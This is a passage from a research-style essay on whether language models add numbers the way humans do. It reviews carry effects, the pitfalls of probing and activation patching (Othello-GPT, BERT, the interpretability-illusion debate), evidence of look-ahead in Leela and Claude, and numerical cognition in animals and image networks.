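| LLaMA2 7B | 64.8 | 60.0 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 72.2 | 67.2 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA2 7B Chat | 61.2 | 54.2 | 7.0 |
| LLaMA2 13B Chat | 65.6 | 59.6 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4 | 72.0 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 78.0 | 78.6 | −0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.4 | 93.6 | 1.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 95.8 | 96.4 | −0.6 |

All four LLaMA2 models did worse on problems with a carry. The p-values ranged from 0.009 to 0.030, so each difference would count as significant on its own. But 23 tests can be expected to produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance, so researchers correct for the number of tests. None of the four differences appears to have survived that correction.

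The result that survived correction is probably the reverse of the human effect. Corrections of this kind keep the smallest p-values first, and the smallest was 0.006, for LLaMA2 7B with step-by-step working. That model solved 33.2% of the problems without a carry and 38.8% of those with one.

The four LLaMA2 losses still look like more than noise because they are similar in size, although the models are closely related and answered the same problems. The two Mixtral models scored about 95%, which left little room for a carry effect to show. Mistral 7B scored 72%, which left plenty of room, but its loss was only 0.4 points. The p-value of 0.835 implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the Mistral 7B data are compatible with a true loss of up to 4 points but rule out a large carry effect.

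Sorting problems by whether they need a carry may also be the wrong test. Baeumel and colleagues found that models struggle when the tens digits add up to 9, whether or not there is a carry into that column. Among random three-digit additions with a three-digit answer, the tens digits add up to 9 in about 18% of those with no carry and about 6% of those with one. A model with this weakness could therefore do slightly better on sums that need a carry. Bie and colleagues also found errors in columns that total 10, which always produce a carry, so these errors would lower accuracy on sums that need one. The two kinds of error could partly cancel out, and a model could have serious trouble with carrying yet be equally accurate on both groups of sums.

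*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after successive stages of training. They did best, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums in which a carry passed through every column. They did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums with digits that suggest carries but don't produce a long chain of them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if each extra carry made a sum harder. But the number of carries doesn't measure difficulty well for people either. The test sums included 9999 + 1, which people find easy even though it has four carries.

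Research on vision offers a stricter comparison than average accuracy. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* describes error consistency, which measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same images. Applied to sums, it would be

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two systems agree on a sum if both get it right or both get it wrong. If a person and a model are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sums. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5.

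A high κ would still not show that people and models use the same method, since some sums may be hard for almost any method. κ also doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. For 36 + 59, forgetting the carry gives 85, while stopping one step short when counting gives 94. A person who answered 85 and a model that answered 94 would count as agreeing because both were wrong.

### Practice and frequency

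Two unlike systems can also show the same pattern of errors because both have met some numbers or sums more often than others. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, found that language models did better at arithmetic when the numbers in the question were more common in their training text. McCoy and colleagues later found a similar effect when GPT-4 counted words. Children also practise small sums more often than large ones, so a model and a child could both do worse as the numbers grow.

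Suppose one system adds by counting up from the larger number and has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. Its error rates when the smaller number is 2, 4 and 8 will be about 2%, 4% and 8%. Suppose another system only memorizes sums, and its error rate halves each time a sum becomes twice as common in its training data. If sums with a 2 are twice as common as sums with a 4, and four times as common as sums with an 8, its error rates could also be 2%, 4% and 8%, and someone who saw only the error rates couldn't tell which system was counting.

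Psychologists disagree about how practice helps people, and frequency could likewise help a language model through memorized sums, better representations of common numbers, or a preference for common answers.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, show how easily the effects of number size and frequency can be confused. They scored each word problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so a problem with 36 and 59 scores about 3.3 and one with 360 and 590 scores about 5.3. They suggest that a higher score might mean more errors because longer numbers may take more tokens and because larger numbers are probably rarer in training text. A higher score could reflect either, so it can't show which one causes the errors.

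A benchmark called GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in school maths problems. Its creators found that 25 models did worse on the changed problems and took this, too hastily, as a sign that the models don't really reason. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only 8. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and after allowing for this, the change was still significant in only half of those 8 models.

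The order in which a model writes the digits of an answer may matter for similar reasons. When *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* asked for the units digit first, the final version of Olmo got 56.9% right, against 85.9% in the usual order. Someone who adds from the right would probably find the reversed order convenient. The two tests used different sums, but the large gap suggests that the unfamiliar format hurt the model more than the convenient order helped it.

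Researchers can separate the effects of size and frequency by comparing common large numbers with rarer small ones. They can also run an experiment that they couldn't run with children, training two copies of a small network on the same sums but making large sums common for one copy and small sums common for the other. If both copies make more errors on larger numbers, frequency can't be the main cause.

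### The length of the working

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the number of tokens they write is a rough substitute for response time. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that models write more on problems that take people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared DeepSeek-R1's token counts with people's response times on seven tasks. The correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them.

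In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that training alone could produce this pattern. If the training data pair hard problems with long demonstrations, a model can learn to write more on hard problems without needing the extra text. When they varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote, including a condition with no reasoning at all, accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. On 12 arithmetic problems, the model wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, while people took longer over the two-digit ones.

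Hu and Wang replied with a newer test of the carry effect. In their data, people were slower on problems with a carry when the numbers appeared as digits (p = 0.007), but not reliably slower when they appeared as words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more on carry problems in digits. The effect was weaker when they pooled its results with those of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (p of about 0.08). Hu and Wang argue that a model that had merely learned to be wordy would be unlikely to match people in such detail.

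There is a reasonable case that the models' longer working on carry problems isn't mere wordiness, but it isn't good evidence about how a model adds in a single pass. A model that writes out column addition has to mention each carry, so its working would be longer for carry problems even if it found each digit by rotating numbers on circles. The result also held at three settings for reasoning effort, but those settings barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic, so they aren't three separate confirmations.

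According to Hu and Wang, De Varda and colleagues say the likeness between models and people concerns only what a rational problem-solver would do, not the algorithm. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that De Varda's team still wants to know whether models and brains represent information in similar ways.

### What Claude said about 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This correctly describes the school method, but the attribution graph showed the model computing a rough estimate and an exact last digit in parallel, with no such carry.

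According to "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Claude learned to explain sums and to do them through different processes. It learned to explain them by imitating its training text, where people usually describe carrying, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal calculation produced the right token. The people who wrote those explanations knew nothing about Claude's internal workings, so learning to predict them would not teach Claude to describe its own method.

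The school explanation provides almost no evidence that Claude carries, because a model that imitates human explanations would be expected to give it whatever method it used. Claude may still carry, since the graph is only an approximation of the model and could have missed a carry. A model could also in principle describe its own calculation, because attention lets it use activity from earlier tokens when it writes an explanation.

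People also misreport their strategies, but their reports often fit their response times. Claude's explanation didn't pass the comparable check against its internal activity.

### When the steps come before the answer

Claude gave its explanation after answering 95, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. Working written before the answer is better evidence of the model's method because it can affect the answer, but the model may not use the steps it writes.

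*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested this on 51 four-digit additions. In a typical solution, the model wrote that the tens came to 12, leaving a 2 and a carry of 1, and then used that 1 in the hundreds. The experiment blocked the model's attention to chosen statements while it wrote the rest, and recorded how often the digit in the relevant column changed.

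Hiding only the statement that used the carry did little more damage than hiding a random statement. The model could still find the carry in the previous statement, so this small effect doesn't show that the written carry was unused. Hiding both statements made the final version of Olmo go wrong significantly more often than hiding a random pair did, so the model evidently relied on that part of its working. Hiding both also disturbed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so losing the carry can't explain all of the damage.

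Another experiment gave each of the three versions of Olmo the working that the others had written. All three did better with working from the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards correct answers. The final version's working therefore contained something useful, although a model could benefit simply by copying an answer from it.

The final version of Olmo finished 291 problems both with and without writing out the steps. It got 93.1% of them right when it wrote out the steps and 86.9% right when it gave only the answer, so it must have some way of adding most of these numbers without writing down a carry.

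Written working can also improve while the information inside the model stays much the same. Probes read the carries about equally well before and after the later stages of training, even though the final version wrote more useful working. So an improvement in written carrying isn't a sign of better carrying inside the network. The internal method may still have changed, since probes can't show which information a model uses.

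The reasoning a model writes out can also be unreliable evidence of how it calculates. De Varda told MIT News that this reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably takes place in an abstract form that isn't language.

Even if a model's written steps were completely reliable, they would leave part of the calculation unexplained. When a model writes that 6 + 9 = 15, it produces the 15 in one or more forward passes. It could do so with a lookup feature, a set of heuristic neurons or positions on a circle, and it would write the same line in each case.

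## When researchers find the structure they expected

Researchers may find a carry when they examine a network with probes and patching. This is evidence that the network uses the human method only if the same tools would not have found a carry in a network that adds some other way.

### A carry that is easy to read

Because a flexible probe can work out a carry from the digits by itself, researchers often use linear probes, which can only multiply each number in the activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. This restriction doesn't help with carries. If the activity contains the two units digits as separate numbers, a linear probe can add them and report a carry whenever the total is above 9.5. It can also get every carry into the hundreds right, including the cascading ones, if it gives the tens digits a weight of 10 and the units digits a weight of 1 and reports a carry whenever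 the total is above 99.5.

The last digit of a column's total is a better target. It is 0 for 0 + 0 and 5 + 5, and 5 for 0 + 5 and 5 + 0. If the network represents the two digits only separately, a linear probe scores each possible answer by adding a contribution from the first digit to one from the second. The first two sums contain the same digits in the same positions as the other two, so each answer's scores add up to the same total across either pair. The probe therefore can't score 0 highest for both of the first two sums and 5 highest for both of the others. If a linear probe can read the last digit, the network has already combined the two digits.

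Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to judge how much a probe's score means. The floor is the score that someone could reach from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the score that someone could reach from all of it. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and measures a probe by

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This matters for the probe that read whole-number carries in Qwen3-4B with 96.8% accuracy. Wen and colleagues used sums of three numbers. Someone who could see only the column immediately to the right of the one receiving the carry would know the carry for certain unless that column's digits added up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens in 20% of random sums. In those cases, guessing the likelier carry would be wrong about one time in six. Using that column alone would therefore give an accuracy of about 1 − 0.2/6 = 96.7%,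 and the probe barely exceeded this. Its score is no evidence that the activity contained anything about columns further to the right. The model's errors are better evidence of that, because they depend on those columns.

Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models. Some of their claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others.

### Random labels and untrained networks

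A probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. These labels have no pattern, so a probe can only memorize them. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
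|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the second could have done so largely by memorizing words.

For carries, a control task could assign a random 0 or 1 to each of the 100 pairs of units digits. This would expose a probe that memorizes pairs, but a probe that adds the digits itself would look highly selective, because it would get the real carries right and do badly on the random ones. Selectivity can also be misleadingly low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that ranked as the least selective on control tasks, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

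Researchers can also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this for a task with an obvious textbook method. Their networks received a number N, a base B and a position D, and had to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. In base 8, for example, 100 is 144, so the digit at position 1 (counting from 0 on the right) is 4. The textbook formula is

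digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For this example, it produces 8, then 12.5, then 12, and finally 4. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they hadn't seen in training.

Linear probes found the textbook quantities where one would expect a staged calculation to put them. At the token for D, they could read Bᴰ almost perfectly (an R² of 1.00) and the quotient nearly as well (0.96), far above the 0.25 and 0.50 obtained from the raw inputs alone. But some of the quantities were almost as readable in untrained copies of the model, which can't have learned any method.

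Darade and Thorat then tested two explanations. If the output positions read the quotient from the token for D, replacing what they read there with its counterpart from another prompt should change the answer whenever the prompts differ in N, B or D. If they read only the position, the replacement should change the answer only when D differs. Replacements from prompts with a different N or B never changed the answer, while those from prompts with a different D produced the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

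The quotient was readable at that token, but the output positions didn't use it. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how those positions combine N, B and D, so the positions might do the division themselves. The experiment shows only that a probe can find the right quantity in a plausible place without finding the calculation.

What a probe finds sometimes affects a model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction that a probe had found (a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in the activity) changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing random features changed it on 0.7%. But *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the directions its probes found had no special causal importance. Even that result wouldn't show that a network can do without the information, because removing a single direction doesn't test whether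 the network needs it (*Refit the Probe*, 2026).

### Patches that create what they find

Patching can mislead too, especially when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and it computes

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

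Only the third unit does any work. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is always 0.

If the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the third unit's activity from an input of 5, the output changes to 5, as it should. Patching the direction that weights the first two units equally also changes the output to 5, because it moves the first unit from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher could conclude that this direction carries the input, when the patch has only switched on a path that the network never uses.

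Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary". They then searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. This should have made no difference, but the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

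In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this last check can also reject a genuine finding. They applied it to the third unit of the tiny network, which alone carries the input to the output, and the patch changed the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the patch in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the predicted name in just 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything.

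Comparing the result with patching the whole layer is still useful, even though the objection to the check is sound. Someone looking for a carry could fit a direction until patching it raised the tens digit by one. If patching the whole layer didn't also raise the digit by one, patching the fitted direction might be working through a path that plays no part in ordinary addition.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

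A more ambitious test compares a network with a complete algorithm, such as column addition. Researchers fit a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, including the carry. They then use the map to swap one variable's value between two inputs and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. If it does every time, the algorithm seems to describe the network.

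*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as the researchers like. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, such as that the network solves the task and no layer loses information about the input. The same network could pass as one that carries and as one that counts up, so passing would not show which method it uses.

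Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they fitted flexible maps between language models and a simple algorithm for the task with Mary and John. The match reached 100% even in untrained models, which can't do the task. When they allowed only linear maps, the fully trained model was the only one that came close to a perfect match.

Linear maps are therefore safer, but they assume that the network stores its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that assumption. Testing on new cases also helps. A flexible map that worked on familiar names failed on test sentences with different ones. Researchers who claim to have found a carry should likewise test their map on numbers they didn't use to fit it.

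### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case of researchers looking for the wrong variable comes from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The training data did not include the state of the board, but 99.99% of the moves the model predicted were legal.

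Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly less often than linear probes of an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the black and white labels. The network had represented the board linearly all along, but from the current player's point of view.

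The two descriptions contain the same information once you know whose turn it is. If it is Black's turn, "mine" means black, and otherwise it means white. A probe has to combine ownership with the turn to get the colour, and a linear probe can't do this for the same reason it can't work out the last digit of 5 + 5.

Intervening on the network did not expose the mistake. Li and colleagues had used their black-and-white probe to flip single discs inside the network, and its predictions then fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 wrong moves, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues, using "mine" and "yours", got 0.10, which is hardly better. Their description was better because it was simpler. They could flip a disc by adding one fixed direction to the network's activity, while the earlier method needed repeated adjustments.

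Nanda and colleagues say the case shows the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also admit that "mine and yours" is a sensible way to describe Othello. But that description doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often identified legal moves in a layer before the whole board became readable, which suggests that it also has a simpler way to find them.

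### Did BERT rediscover grammar?

Before neural networks became standard, programs that analysed language usually worked in stages. They identified parts of speech, then the sentence's structure, then who did what to whom, and later which words referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for these stages in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

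Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each stage. The first probe used only the input to BERT's layers, and each later probe added one more layer. They recorded how much each layer improved the score. They also trained a probe on all the layers at once and checked which ones it relied on. By both measures, parts of speech came first on average, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles and shared reference.

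Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this work in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the claimed separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". They used their own probe, which also accounted for each word's position, the stage of training and the random starting weights, and found stronger regularities than the order of the layers. They doubt that "pseudo-cognitive appeals to layer depth" are the best way to explain BERT.

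The original evidence was weaker than the title suggests. The two measures agreed on the order of the steps but not on which layers carried them out. In the larger version of BERT, most of the improvement in probe performance came in layers 1 to 7, while the combined probe relied mainly on layers 9 to 20. The order may also reflect difficulty, as it may in the learning curves of Qiu and colleagues. A probe could identify 89% of parts of speech before BERT's first layer because most words usually have the same one, but no probe could tell what a pronoun refers to without the rest of the text.

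Tenney and colleagues were more careful in the text than in the title. They warned that finding a pattern "does not tell us how it is used" and showed that BERT often departed from the expected order on individual sentences. In a strict pipeline, later stages never change the results of earlier ones. But in a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", BERT first labeled Toronto a city, then changed the label to a sports team only after identifying Toronto as what the player had "smoked".

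### Two human ideas that held up

Chess players often choose a move because of what they plan to do after the opponent replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of planning in the network behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network picks a move in one forward pass and treats each square of the board as a token.

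If the network looks ahead, its choice of move should depend on activity at the square where its following move will land. A network that only recognized good-looking moves would not be expected to depend particularly on that square. Jenner and colleagues found that patching activity at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the choice. They also found attention heads that move information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time.

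In the other example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". They had set out to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes, so they can't have found planning just because they wanted to.

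Both studies used an intervention to test a prediction that did not follow from a simpler account. In Claude, the intervention also produced a specific new ending, which is more convincing than damaged output. The BERT study had no intervention. The first Othello study had a good one, but it didn't compare the black-and-white description with a rival.

The successful claims are also modest. Researchers claim that the model already represents a later move or word when it makes an earlier choice, and that this representation affects the choice. They don't claim that Leela considers one move after another as a person does, or that Claude tries out rhymes in its head. Jenner and colleagues present their result as proof that look-ahead can arise in a network, not as an account of how Leela chooses every move.

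### Which of these mistakes were anthropomorphic?

Very few of these mistakes involved treating a network as a person. Describing the discs on an Othello board as black and white takes a spectator's point of view. "Mine" and "yours" is the more human description, because it takes a player's. The stages in BERT came from software that engineers had designed, and the formula for digits in another base came from a textbook. In each case, people chose a variable that seemed natural to them, without crediting the network with a human trait.

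Loose human vocabulary is a separate matter, and avoiding it would not have prevented the mistake about Othello. Nanda and colleagues write of making the model "believe" in an altered board, but their experiment would be just as good if they had written "represent". Researchers turned "planning" and "look-ahead", which are also human words, into predictions that could have failed.

The clearest anthropomorphic failure is the idea that GPT-J makes the typical human mistake of forgetting to carry. Qiu and colleagues also anthropomorphize when they suggest that transformers and people share cognitive processes, but that claim has been neither proven nor refuted.

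A failure rate calculated from these examples would be unreliable, because researchers are more likely to publish a template that worked, or one that failed in a surprising way, than one that produced no notable result. Othello-GPT and BERT also attracted follow-up studies because the first claims about them were famous. Many other claims may be just as wrong, but nobody has checked them.

### A fair test for carrying

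To test fairly whether a network carries, researchers need a rival account and an experiment in which the two accounts predict different answers. For 35 + 54, the school account is that the network adds 3 and 5 to get 8 tens, then adds a carry of 0 from the units. The rough-total account, which fits what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is that the network estimates the total, works out that the last digit is 9, and chooses the number ending in 9 that is nearest its estimate. Both accounts lead to 89, so the answer alone can't distinguish them.

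The test is to copy activity into this sum from two others, one component at a time. The first is 15 + 26 = 41 and the second is 11 + 20 = 31. They have the same tens digits and the same last digit, but only the first needs a carry. The new answer depends on what the component contains:

| What the component contains | Copied from 15 + 26 | Copied from 11 + 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 99 | 89 |
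| A rough total | 39 | 29 |
| The tens digits' total, before any carry | 39 | 39 |
| The finished tens digit | 49 | 39 |

If the component contains the carry, copying it from 15 + 26 brings over a 1, which raises the tens digit from 8 to 9, while copying it from 11 + 20 brings over a 0 and changes nothing. If the component contains a rough total, copying it from 15 + 26 brings over an estimate near 41, so the answer would become 39, the nearest number ending in 9. Copying it from 11 + 20 brings over an estimate near 31, so the answer would become 29.

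A component that reliably produced 39 and then 29 would refute the school account for that network, because no single quantity copied from column addition could turn 89 into 29. A component that produced 99 and left 89 unchanged would refute the rough-total account, because an estimate near 41 can't lead to 99. If some components did one and some the other, the network would be using both a carry and an estimate, and neither account would be complete. If no component did either, the test would be inconclusive, because the information might be spread over several components, and the researcher would then have to try groups of them.

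The last two rows of the table guard against misinterpreting a component that, late in the calculation, may simply contain the finished tens digit. Copying that digit would change the answer under either account. The researcher needs both sums because one alone can't always distinguish these cases. Copying from 15 + 26 gives 39 whether the component contains a rough total or the tens digits' total, but copying from 11 + 20 gives 29 for the rough total and 39 for the tens digits' total.

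Llama-3-8B would be a good first model to test because it writes a two-digit answer as one token. *Modular Arithmetic* has already run a similar experiment on it, but chose the neurons using sums without carries. A new test should choose components using sums with and without carries, then test them on other numbers. It should copy the activity of whole neurons rather than of a direction fitted to produce 99, and check that random groups of the same number of neurons don't have the same effect.

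The test can't distinguish a carry potential from a whole-number carry. Only sums close to the threshold could separate them. The test also can't distinguish a position on GPT-J's circle of period 100 from a rough total.

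## What other species and other artificial systems show

There is fairly good evidence that monkeys, bees and neural networks not trained on human text judge rough quantities as people do, but the evidence that they work out exact sums as people do is poor. If they all used the same methods as people, the most likely explanation would be that those methods suit the nature of numbers. Researchers could then reasonably expect to find the same methods in a new language model.

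### A rough sense of number

People can see that one tree has more apples than another without counting, an ability psychologists call the approximate number sense. How well it works depends on the ratio between the numbers. Telling 8 dots from 16 is as easy as telling 16 from 32, because one number is twice the other in both cases. Telling 16 from 24 is harder than telling 8 from 16, even though the difference is 8 in both cases.

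This is an example of Weber's law, which Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, writes as

ΔS / S = k

Here S is a quantity, ΔS is the smallest change someone can notice, and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. Cacioli gives a range of 0.10 to 0.25 for k when people judge numbers. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 12 from 10, but needs 120 to notice a difference from 100.

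A brain could follow this law in at least two ways. It could place numbers on a logarithmic scale, where 8 and 16 are as far apart as 16 and 32, and read every position with equal precision. Or it could space the numbers evenly and read the larger ones less precisely. Both would lead to much the same choices between sets of dots, so the law, though well established, doesn't settle how the brain represents a number.

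Cantlon and Brannon (2007) showed monkeys and college students two sets of dots and had them choose the picture with the total number of dots. Both groups did worse when the right and wrong answers were closer in ratio. In an experiment by Rugani, Regolin and Vallortigara (2009), young chicks watched objects disappear behind two screens, then saw some of them move from one screen to the other. The chicks then usually went to the screen that hid more objects. *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* also lists raccoons, dolphins, songbirds and salamanders among animals with some numerical ability.

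All these animals are vertebrates, so they may have inherited a sense of number from a common ancestor. If they did, the similarity between them is evidence of one inherited solution rather than of many species finding the same solution independently.

### Can bees add?

Honeybees would be a better test of independence, because more than 400 million years of evolution separate them from us. In *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction* (2019), Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues trained 14 bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze, where they saw a card with one to five shapes. If the shapes were blue, the bee had to choose the arm of the maze whose card showed one more shape, and if they were yellow, the arm whose card showed one fewer. Bees got sugar water for a right choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one.

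After 100 choices, the researchers tested the bees without rewards on a card with three shapes, a number they had never seen as a starting point. The results were:

| Starting card | Right answer | Wrong answer | Bees correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | 4 | 5 | 72.1% |
| 3 blue | 4 | 2 | 66.4% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 1 | 63.6% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 4 | 67.9% |

In *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019), the same team explains how the design rules out simpler strategies. A bee that always chose the larger number after blue would fail when the options were 4 and 5. A bee that always chose the card most like the starting card would fail in training whenever the wrong option had the same number of shapes as the starting card.

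Each of these strategies fails alone, but a mixture of similar ones could do quite well on the tests. Suppose that after seeing three blue shapes, a bee chooses the number closest to 3 on half the trials and any number above 3 on the other half. When the options are 4 and 5, the first rule always leads it to 4 and the second does so half the time, so it is right on 75% of trials. When the options are 4 and 2, the first rule leads it to 4 half the time and the second always does, so it is again right on 75%. The bees scored slightly lower than this, so their scores don't show that they added one.

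The review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* describes a related objection from Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer, who argued that the tests were not demanding enough and that Howard's team should have included different problems with the same answer, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1. The team replied that it had used thousands of patterns and controlled for features such as density and total area.

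MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, give more reason for doubt. They trained 20 honeybees to choose cards with more shapes or cards with fewer, using the same cards as an earlier study of bees. The bees got 71% right on new shapes. The researchers then tested them with cards on which two shapes had more edge, a wider outline and more alternation between light and dark than three shapes did. The bees' choices matched the number rule only 37% of the time, so they had mostly learned the visual cues. A simulated network of nine neurons that responded only to the alternation between light and dark also learned the task.

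MaBouDi and colleagues didn't test addition, so their result doesn't refute Howard's. But they knew of no recent study that had controlled for the pattern of light and dark. Pahl, Si and Zhang (2013), in *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, also found that insects in the experiments they reviewed couldn't tell numbers above four apart, although under Weber's law 5 and 10 should be as easy to tell apart as 2 and 4. Bees' performance with small numbers is therefore not yet good evidence that they have the same number sense as people.

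### Number detectors in image networks

Artificial networks share no ancestors with us, which makes them useful for this question. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network only to recognize objects in photographs, then showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots. Nearly 10% of the units in its last feature layer responded most strongly to a particular number. These units were less selective for larger numbers, as Weber's law would suggest.

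Kim and colleagues (2021) then found such units in untrained networks with random weights. They proposed that these units combine signals that rise with the number of dots and signals that fall as the number rises. If so, a network can produce something like a number neuron without practice at counting or knowledge of objects.

Zhang and Wu (2020) treated the appearance of number units in random networks as a warning sign. They argued that Nasr and colleagues had used too few images for a network with so many units, so their analysis would find apparent number detectors almost anywhere. A count of dots is also unlikely to help a network recognize objects, so these units may play no part in what it does.

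### Numbers as sizes and as strings

People's number sense also affects how they handle written numbers. They take longer to say that 9 is larger than 8 than to say that it is larger than 2, which psychologists call the distance effect. Shaki and colleagues found a version of it in GPT-3, using the model's confidence in place of response time. GPT-3 was more confident when comparing numbers that were further apart and animals that differed more in size. With months of the year, the effect reversed. GPT-3 was more confident about the order of neighbouring months than of distant ones, possibly because neighbouring months appeared together more often in its training data.

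Newer models also show both patterns. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) compared models' accuracy on items one step and six steps apart in an order. When models relied on what they had learned in training, they did better on the distant items in 82 of 110 pairings of a model with a dimension such as city population. When they had to learn the order from the prompt, 15 of 22 models did worse on the distant items. Most models also needed more written reasoning for the distant items, as expected if they worked through the order one link at a time. A distance effect depends on how a model learned the order, so it isn't always a sign of a mental number line.

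A language model also has to deal with how numbers are spelled, which isn't an issue with dots. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The ratings reflected both the difference between the numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale and the number of digits that would have to change to turn one into the other, a measure that puts 100 and 200 close together. Together the two measures explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 61% for the logarithmic difference alone and 21% for digit changes alone.

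This mixture can produce bad decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a chemical at 785 parts per million and could choose a test tube with 685 or one with 791. On problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube, the one whose number shared more digits with the target, 37% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

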